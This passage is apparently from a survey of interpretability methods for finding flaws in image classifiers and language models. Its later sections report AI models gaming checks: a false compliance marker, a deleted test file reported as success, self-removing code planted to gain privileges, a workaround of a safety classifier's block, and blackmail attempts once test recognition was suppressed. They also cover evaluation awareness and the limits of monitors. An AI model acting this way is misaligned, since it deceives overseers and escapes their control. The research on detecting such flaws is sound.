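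Suppose a tag raises only the first of two activations, while the brightness of the image raises or lowers both together. A good detector cancels the brightness by subtracting most of the second activation from the first, so its direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). A classifier with gradient (0.9, 1) gains 0.9 for each unit of tag, but its sensitivity along the detector's direction is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so TCAV would miss a concept that the model uses. A safer estimate of the concept's direction is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, provided that nothing else differs between the two sets. When Fel and colleagues trained a bird classifier to ignore the background, accuracy in the group of images with the worst results was about 90 per cent with this difference of means and about 80 per cent with a probe's direction.

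### Joining the concept to its place in the image

TCAV gives one number for a whole class and doesn't locate the concept in any picture. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) combined concept and location in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method, CRP, passes relevance back from the output as LRP does, but at a chosen layer it lets relevance through only at the set C of neurons that stand for a concept:

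R_i = Σ_{j in C} (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j.

In the two-pixel network from the explanation of LRP, two hidden neurons contributed 8 and 2 to the output of 10. Suppose the first neuron detects printed letters and the second detects fur. The CRP map for letters gives 6 to the corner pixel and 2 to the pixel on the animal, while the map for fur gives 1 to each. The maps add up to the ordinary heatmap of 7 and 3, so CRP has split that heatmap by concept. The totals of 8 and 2 rank the concepts by importance.

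The method doesn't need a predefined list of concepts. It ranks the network's channels, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the image, by their relevance to the answer. It then shows the pictures in which each channel contributed most. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet picture of a safe. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark, and the example pictures showed that the channels active there responded to thin white strokes in written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels showed that they had helped the model recognise the safe but weren't essential.

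They then searched for other classes in which one of these channels mattered. The channel also contributed to correct answers for whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, and many of those images carried similar watermarks, some of them hard to see. But it also helped the model recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads, which are legitimate features to use. So accurately naming a concept isn't enough to determine whether relying on it is a flaw.

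The team also tested whether people could use these explanations, with 25 participants for each of five methods. Participants had to say whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. With CRP, they recognised the influence in 89.1 per cent of cases where it existed and correctly denied it in 72.6 per cent of cases where it didn't. The rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms was therefore about 0.62, compared with about 0.28 for Grad-CAM heatmaps and 0.03 for integrated gradients, another heatmap method, although users of integrated gradients reported the highest confidence. All the participants knew about the border in advance, so the experiment tested whether people could confirm a flaw they already suspected.

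### Three planted signals

Adebayo and colleagues had published a harder test earlier in 2022, in which the monitor might not know the signal. They used hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in one class of each dataset. They then used the models' spurious scores to select clearly spurious and clearly normal ones, and compared the two groups' explanations on three measures.

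| Measure | Explanations compared | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model on an image with the signal; an ideal explanation that marks only the signal | The method finds a signal the monitor knows to include |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models on images without the signal | Nothing alerts a monitor who has no image with the signal |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious models on images with the signal | A sound model looks flawed |

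Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity. Known-signal detection ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The false-alarm measure for the tag ranged from 0.45 to 0.73. On images without the tag, three of the four heatmap methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for cause for concern, so the two models' heatmaps did look different. The researchers still conclude that the methods fail here. That seems right, because a monitor normally has no version of the model without the flaw to compare with, and two models without the flaw might differ as much.

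The researchers tested concept scores with TCAV. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors examine, such as the wrist and finger joints, and the researchers added the planted signals as further concepts. When the tag and the stripes were among the concepts, the scores revealed reliance on them, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps. The scores missed reliance on the blur even when it was included as a concept. With only the medical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones.

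The third method ranks training images by their influence on the model's error for a given test image. When a monitor chose a test image with the tag, tagged training images filled the top of the list. A monitor who didn't suspect the tag could easily misread this, because tagged images all belong to one class. A common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked images share the test image's class, and the flawed models scored better on it.

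The study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, used the same three kinds of explanation. The median ratings for sound models put the ratings of flawed ones in context (1 means the participant would definitely not recommend the model, 5 that they definitely would):

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
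|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only concept scores combined with a warning brought the median rating of a flawed model below the midpoint of the five-point scale, and Adebayo and colleagues limit even this success to visible signals. The warning also lowered the sound model's rating by one point, and the gap between sound and flawed models was one point with or without it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be general suspicion, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

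The failure with unknown signals occurs because TCAV tests each concept separately. A model that has learned to use a tag may remain as sensitive to the wrist as a sound model. If the list of concepts includes the wrist and the finger joints but not the tag, the description can be the same for both models, in which case even a skilled monitor can't use it to tell them apart.

An early remedy, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the cutting step isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur. In a later study with 465 participants, *VisionLogic* (2025) found that its automatically discovered concepts helped people detect biases better than ACE's did.

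### Concepts without labels

A sparse autoencoder gets its concepts from the activations alone. For each activation vector a, an encoder computes a list z of feature strengths, and a dictionary D holds one direction for each feature. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to

minimise the sum of ‖a − zD‖² over the data, with z ≥ 0 and at most k non-zero entries in each z.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third. With k = 1, the autoencoder can use only one direction, so it must use the third. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction in which a tag moves the activations, the autoencoder has a feature for the tag, even though nobody labeled the tags. Someone still has to look at the images that activate the feature and name it.

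*Position* (2025) argues that the right use for sparse autoencoders is finding concepts that nobody has specified, since simpler methods often beat them at acting on concepts that researchers have already specified. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They had four image generators draw pictures from the captions of 10,000 real photographs, then passed the real and generated pictures through a separate vision network, DINOv2, and compared them on 32,000 features. All four generators failed to reproduce the plain white areas of documents and drew overly heavy shadows under animals, and one of them, Kandinsky, left out pans. The features describe the generators' outputs, not their internal workings.

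Ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn quite different dictionaries from different random starting points, so a monitor might find a feature for a flaw in one run and not in the next. Bohacek and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations.

### A chest drain in every pneumothorax case

Fel and colleagues also tested whether unlabelled features could expose a shortcut that ordinary test data don't reveal. Doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on X-rays. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. This problem also occurs outside artificial datasets. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested a medical image model on a large public collection. Among patients without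 pneumothorax, the model's confidence that they had the disease was higher for those with a drain.

Fel and colleagues built a training set in which pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and a drain always appeared together. From CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, they took 576 images with both and 576 with neither. They trained a linear classifier on these images, using an existing X-ray encoder whose weights they left unchanged. On a test set with the same pairing, a classifier that detects only drains is indistinguishable from one that detects only collapsed lungs. To expose the shortcut, they built a test set of 100 patients, with 25 for each of the four combinations of disease and drain status. The classifier's accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for the same classifier trained on balanced data.

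The team then trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the encoder's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes in the paired data. Signs of the drain and signs of the disease both predict the label in that data, so statistics alone could do little more to separate them. The next step required knowing what counts as evidence of a collapsed lung. The team showed a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five X-rays that most strongly activated each feature, with the active regions highlighted, and the model scored the feature from 0 to 10.

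The researchers ran this step with two prompts. The first explained that every pneumothorax case in the data had a drain and asked for tubes, drains, catheters and lines. It yielded 24 features with a score of at least 8. The second didn't mention drains and asked for any cue that wasn't itself evidence of pneumothorax. It yielded 38 features, including 18 of those 24. The language model therefore found three quarters of the tube features without being told about the drains, so in this case using unlabelled features removed the need to name the shortcut in advance.

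The general prompt did provide some help, though. It listed medical devices, image borders and printed text as typical examples of cues that don't count as evidence, which covered the drain's category without mentioning the drain itself.

The general prompt also flagged features for heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image. If the drain were the only shortcut and the list of 24 were correct, 20 of the 38 flags, or 53 per cent, would be false alarms. The true share may well be lower, because leads and text can also correlate with the disease in these data. But the autoencoder's features come from the encoder, which represents many things that the classifier on top of it may ignore. The researchers didn't test separately whether the classifier relies on each flagged feature, and they ran the language model only on features from the paired data. The experiment therefore doesn't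 show how many alarms a sound classifier would cause.

Fel and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on the flagged features. In several versions, its worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded the 56.0 per cent from balanced training. This is weaker evidence than the detection result, because the team used drain labels to balance both the 600 further X-rays that converted the flags into directions and the validation set used to choose the settings. Someone facing an unknown shortcut would have neither set. Each test group also had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The drain labels came from an automatic detector, since CheXpert has none. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that its own drain detector for the same collection reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images.

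Other researchers have tried to replace the judgement about meaning with a calculation. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) computes how concept activations would have to change to correct a model's mistakes. Activations of concepts behind a shortcut tend to rise when the correction is for a missed case and fall when it is for a false alarm, while those of genuine evidence differ less between the two. The method needs no labels for the shortcut, but it presumably reveals little if the classifier makes almost no mistakes on the available data. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses graphs linking visual concepts to flag concepts that a model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased data.

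All of these searches depend on the concept having a recognisable direction of its own. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis will miss anything the vision network or the autoencoder represents poorly. A chest drain is an easy case because it is a distinct object that a language model can recognise in five pictures. A background blur like the one Adebayo and colleagues planted has no outline and alters everything behind the subject. Its effect might be spread over many features that each look harmless alone.

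## Flaws visible in a language model's activations but not in its text

Much of a language model's computation does not appear in its text, even though the text gives a monitor far more to read than an image classifier's label does. Evidence of a flaw may therefore exist only in the model's activations. Researchers have searched for such evidence with sparse autoencoders, described earlier for image models, and with newer tools that turn activations into words.

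### A persona feature that rose before the answers changed

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Researchers had found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each dataset. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

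To find out what had changed inside the model, they ran 44 test questions through it before and after fine-tuning and described the activations with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. For each feature they computed

change = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before.

They steered the model with each of 1,000 features that had shown large increases. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, which tests whether the direction affects the output or is only correlated with it. For ten features, strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters.

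The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment questions. Its scores rose above zero only when the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

It is less clear whether the model trained on 5 per cent bad data had a flaw. It may have been prone to rare harmful answers that 44 questions didn't bring out, or it may have been harmless, in which case an alarm would have correctly detected the bad data but wrongly implied bad behaviour. The feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in this study, but the researchers had selected it by comparing many of the same models. A model trained to cheat on coding problems provides better evidence. It also scored 0 per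 cent on the misalignment questions, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that this kind of training had increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search was relatively easy, since they already knew the bad behaviour, had questions that elicited it, and were comparing a model before and after a brief fine-tuning. When they repeated the ranking without those questions, using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, along with three features for sarcastic characters. An auditor with no prior suspicion could have found it by reading that list, but would have had to judge which of the 100 features mattered.

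### Translating an activation into words

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with the features in its dictionary, and someone has to work out what each feature means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary sentences instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an NLA built from two networks that both start as copies of the language model under study.

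The activation verbalizer receives a single activation vector h, inserted into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description z of a few hundred tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only this description and returns an estimate of the original vector, AR(z). Training reduces the reconstruction loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the true activation as its target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a description earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor comes to h. To report the quality of the result, the researchers compare the loss with that of a guesser who always answers with the average activation h̄:

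fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each is a squared distance of 0.5 from their average, (0.5, 0.5). If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, each squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. The NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations is missing from the text.

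The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true, and in some early experiments the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore begin by training both networks on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which on its own brings the fraction to about 0.3 or 0.4. They also checked whether the trained pairs of networks used a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

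### What the activations added when a model cheated

Anthropic used verbalizers and sparse autoencoders on early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it later gave to selected organisations for cyber defence. The model's *System Card* (April 2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, describes several episodes in which the model broke a rule.

In one training task, the instructions forbade macros, Python and scripts, but the model wrote a script with macros. The script began with the line No_macro_used=True, which set a variable that the rest of the code never used. The verbalizer's descriptions of the activations at those tokens included "compliance marker" and "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although the model's own text never mentioned a grader. A reader could have detected the broken rule from the script alone, since it contained both the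 macros and the false marker. The activations added evidence that the marker was meant to hide the violation and wasn't just a clumsy leftover.

In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test. It then deleted that test's file, reasoning in its text that removing a file is different from modifying one, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Again the text never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens, and some mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

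In the same episode, the sparse autoencoder's features for knowingly breaking a rule and for illegal or harmful acts were active, but the researchers found none for a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer because the grader theme recurred so often, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned a feature for graders. That may be right, but the task instructions had stated that most of the reward would come from making the failing tests pass. Some trace of grading in the activations was therefore likely, and a verbalizer could describe a faint trace as an explicit worry.

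In a more puzzling case, from a coding session, the model's features conflicted with the verbalizer's descriptions. A safety classifier, a separate program that screens the model's actions, blocked the model from writing a script with a flag that switches off permission checks. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then left the flag out of the script, built in a place to add it later, and wrote a comment telling the user to add it at launch. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the comment didn't refer to concealment. But the verbalizer's descriptions from the moment of the first block presented the task as legitimate and leaving the flag to the user as "the right call".

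A monitor with only the features would probably have suspected deliberate concealment, while one with only the verbalizer's descriptions might have seen an honest misjudgement. Anthropic considers the two compatible because it interprets the features as tracking the circumvention of a check, and the descriptions as showing that the model considered this acceptable. The features and descriptions also come from slightly different moments. Still, the model had just conceded in writing that the block was right, which fits poorly with the descriptions. The classifier also caught the workaround, and the model then wrote a clean script.

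The two tools agreed in a more serious episode with an earlier version of the model. The model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it planted self-removing code in a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. In a comment, it gave an innocent reason for the removal, that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation fired during the removal, which the verbalizer described as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The tools also agreed when the model widened a confidence interval to disguise a leaked answer. This agreement is reassuring, but both tools read the same activations and may make related mistakes.

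Even an accurately named feature can be hard to interpret. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and searched the memory of a running program for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Weakening that feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means instead. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model refused to continue more often. The feature therefore partly restrained the model, and a monitor who took its strength as a measure of bad intent would have misread it.

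These episodes are mostly diagnoses, but Anthropic also used the features to find problems during training. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak strength was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. A program built on Claude filtered out transcripts in which, for example, the model had merely been reading about deception. One of the remaining transcripts showed the model searching the file system for grading criteria and eventually finding them. The model's commands were visible in the transcript, so the feature helped by picking out that transcript from a great many. Anthropic gives examples of such finds but no false-alarm rate.

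### Whether thoughts of a grader cause anything

Anthropic did not test whether the model's apparent awareness of a grader caused the false marker or the deleted file. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of causal link in a much simpler setting, with Claude Opus 4.6.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, included a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. Without the formula, the model always produced an odd number. With it, the model almost always produced an even number and never mentioned the reward. The outputs alone show that the model disobeyed, but the verbalizer's descriptions also gave a reason, since they referred to even numbers being rewarded.

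The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the resulting vectors as a steering direction. Adding this direction at a single token of the formula made odd answers much more common, and it worked better than a random direction, so the representation of the reward helped cause the even answers. The experiment is fragile, however, because changing the size of the reward altered the result dramatically and the effect did not appear with the public version of the model. The reward rule was also stated in the prompt, whereas Mythos Preview's presumed macro checker was not.

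In June 2026, Anthropic reported a test closer to real training in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Researchers steered against representations of a grader on coding tasks where the model seemed especially likely to write for one. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct and declare that it had followed instructions. It also earned less reward, though the content of its solutions changed little. Grader awareness thus influenced how this model presented its work, but the test did not show that such awareness causes cheating.

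### How far to trust the descriptions

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it is good at inventing plausible stories. It could use a few hints in an activation to guess what a cheating model would be likely to think, and present the guess as a finding. The training may encourage this. To generate the first-stage summaries, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage, which partly explains why the verbalizer's output resembles an inner monologue.

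Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for invention in statements they could check against the text the model had been reading. They found false statements at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly level throughout training. Broad themes were more often right than details. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show reliably whether any single statement was true.

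These results justify the researchers' trust in repeated themes over isolated details. By that standard, the references to a grader in the test-deletion episode are fairly good evidence that the activations represented grading. But the results concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the input itself. There is no comparable record of a model's reasoning, so the error rate for claims about it is unknown.

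Steering offers a partial check on such claims. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description at the end of that line indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering might only have made that word more likely. The odd-number experiment is stronger evidence because its edit mentioned a penalty and changed the choice between odd and even. Both experiments show that changing a description's central claim can change the model's behaviour in the expected way, but they don't confirm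 every sentence in the description.

The most convincing confirmation came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts in English. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it represented the user as a native speaker of that language, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Other support comes from an attribution graph in a case where the model misreported a tool's result, and from contests in which auditors used a verbalizer to look for planted flaws.

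### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Anthropic checks much of a model's conduct in staged scenarios. If a model recognises a scenario as a test, its good behaviour there may poorly predict its behaviour elsewhere. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it is unverbalized when the model's activations indicate it but its text doesn't mention it.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed the scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. It then ran the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns and had another model grade the descriptions.

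| Evidence of awareness in audit turns | Share |
|---|---|
| In the activations or the text, in most cases only the activations | 7.6% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| None | 83.0% |

In one such case, a customer of a fictional credit union hinted at suicidal intent while arranging who would inherit an account. The model gently offered a crisis line and wrote about the customer as a real person in distress, but the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned an AI safety test. For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from coding sessions inside the company and found latent awareness in seven, or 0.3 per cent. This rate was much lower than in the audits, but the sessions were also less dramatic, and Anthropic notes that real situations with higher stakes might produce more false suspicion.

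Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a scenario for a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less likely to do so and checked whether the verbalizer's readings shifted accordingly. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if the description of any sampled token referred to an evaluation.

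The researchers first compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model's text showed no awareness of being tested. Among 50 internal coding sessions it flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive coding and 26 per cent for a well-known set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with users.

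The researchers also steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. This check is the least independent, since a verbalizer that reads activations should respond to an added "test" direction even if the model does not otherwise represent its situation as a test. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a casual request from someone with a new laboratory result. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

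The results support using the verbalizer to compare one test with another, which is all the researchers claim. The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The rule can also miss many cases. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, so describing every token of such a response takes a lot of compute.

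Other tools don't settle the matter, because their results often differ from the verbalizer's. Anthropic measured awareness in Mythos 5 with verbalizer descriptions, with probes, and by asking the model after each conversation how likely it was to have been a test. All of these measures distinguished audits from real coding sessions and rose with the suspiciousness of the scenario, but they correlated only weakly with each other across audit transcripts. For scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those for actual sessions, while the verbalizer and the follow-up question indicated much more awareness. The tools may measure different aspects of awareness, or some may be unreliable.

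### Behaviour after researchers suppress the awareness

If awareness of a test makes a model behave better, then weakening the internal signs of that awareness should make it behave worse. Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview against directions for being tested, being monitored, and acting differently when observed. The controls were directions with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without any steering.

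Another Anthropic team obtained a more striking result with a different tool. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for listing the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation h_ℓ affects the final layer, and average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. The score for every token in the vocabulary is then

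scores = W × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ),

where W is the matrix with which the model normally turns its final activations into tokens, and norm rescales the vector. The highest-scoring words form the readout. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation tends to make the model write in general, whatever its effect in one particular sentence.

The researchers use the name J-space for the activations that a few of these word directions can express. They compare it to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many other processes can use. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the model's answer from eight to six when it is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the J-space makes up less than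 a tenth of the model's internal activity.

The team applied the lens to the blackmail test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional". As the model read about the affair, the readout also contained "leverage" and "blackmail". A sound model that understood the emails might well represent blackmail too, so those words alone are weak evidence of a flaw.

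The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words and ran each of six versions of the test 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7 per cent. Recognition of the test had therefore been holding back a harmful tendency that did not appear in the outputs at all. The model still declined in the great majority of runs and gave ethical reasons for doing so, so recognition was not the only restraint. The model's awareness of the test was visible in its text, since it had stated it openly in most of the unaltered runs.

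In the same paper, the team gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that earlier researchers had trained to cheat. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared prominently in the readout at the start of its responses, while almost none appeared for a sound baseline model. The signal was already substantial in a version that had been fine-tuned on documents describing such cheating but not yet rewarded for cheating, so the words may partly reflect what the model had read about.

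The lens can also miss flaws. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued it in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that had become equally automatic might not appear in the readout.

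### A flaw or a reason to distrust the test

A model does not obviously break any norm by recognising a test. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, Claude may point out that it might be in a test, but should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is. The flaw under that norm is a difference in behaviour, and awareness matters because it can hide that difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency evaluation invariance. Test results would still be valid for a fully invariant model even if it recognised every test.

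In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how much the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its behaviour. According to cheema, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, the range for awareness linked to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. None of these figures can be compared with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns and used a different method.

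cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is sound, because a judge who connects an internal readout to a choice hasn't shown that the model would have chosen differently without it.

An experiment on outputs provides some of the missing evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs for Fable 5.2 and from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The experiment covers one environment and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but it measures cheating directly, without access to activations. Internal measures are still needed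 to determine how often the model recognises an unannounced test.

For some tests, it may be impossible to remove a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic points out that the most extreme scenarios, such as a request to buy nuclear material, might seem staged to a model even if they really happened. If so, the model would be just as suspicious in real life as in the test, and the test would still be fair. Anthropic can't yet tell whether this is so, because it has no reliable supply of real conversations with comparable stakes.

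## Flaws visible in circuits

Circuits are meant to show how a language model gets from a question to an answer, while features and verbalizer descriptions show only what it represents at a given moment. Researchers usually treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, with a connection wherever one component's output can feed into another. A circuit is a small part of this graph. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the two usual checks on a circuit. Disabling it should damage the behaviour it is meant to explain, and it should still produce that behaviour when everything else is disabled.

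### Building and testing an attribution graph

The nodes of a circuit can be whole layers, single neurons or features. An attribution graph uses features and explains one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's version of the method. Language models contain attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP layers' output instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

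Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a more readable copy of the model. For an 18-layer research model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts, which is too low to explain a particular answer. The researchers therefore add error nodes for each prompt, which make up the difference between the copy and the original. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the input to each feature t is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes s:

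contribution of s to t = a_s × w_st,

where a_s is the strength of node s and w_st is the weight of the connection. For example, a "Texas" feature with strength 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 3 to it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the contributions so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, multiply them along every path to the output, and add up the products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the answer "Austin" gets 0.8 of its input from "say Austin" and 0.2 directly from "Dallas". "Say Austin" gets 0.6 from "Texas" and 0.4 from "say a capital", and "Texas" gets all of its input from "Dallas". The total influence of "Dallas" is 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, while that of "say a capital" is 0.4 × 0.8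 = 0.32.

Removing the nodes with little influence typically shrinks a graph tenfold and reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth. Researchers then group related features by hand until a person can read the graph.

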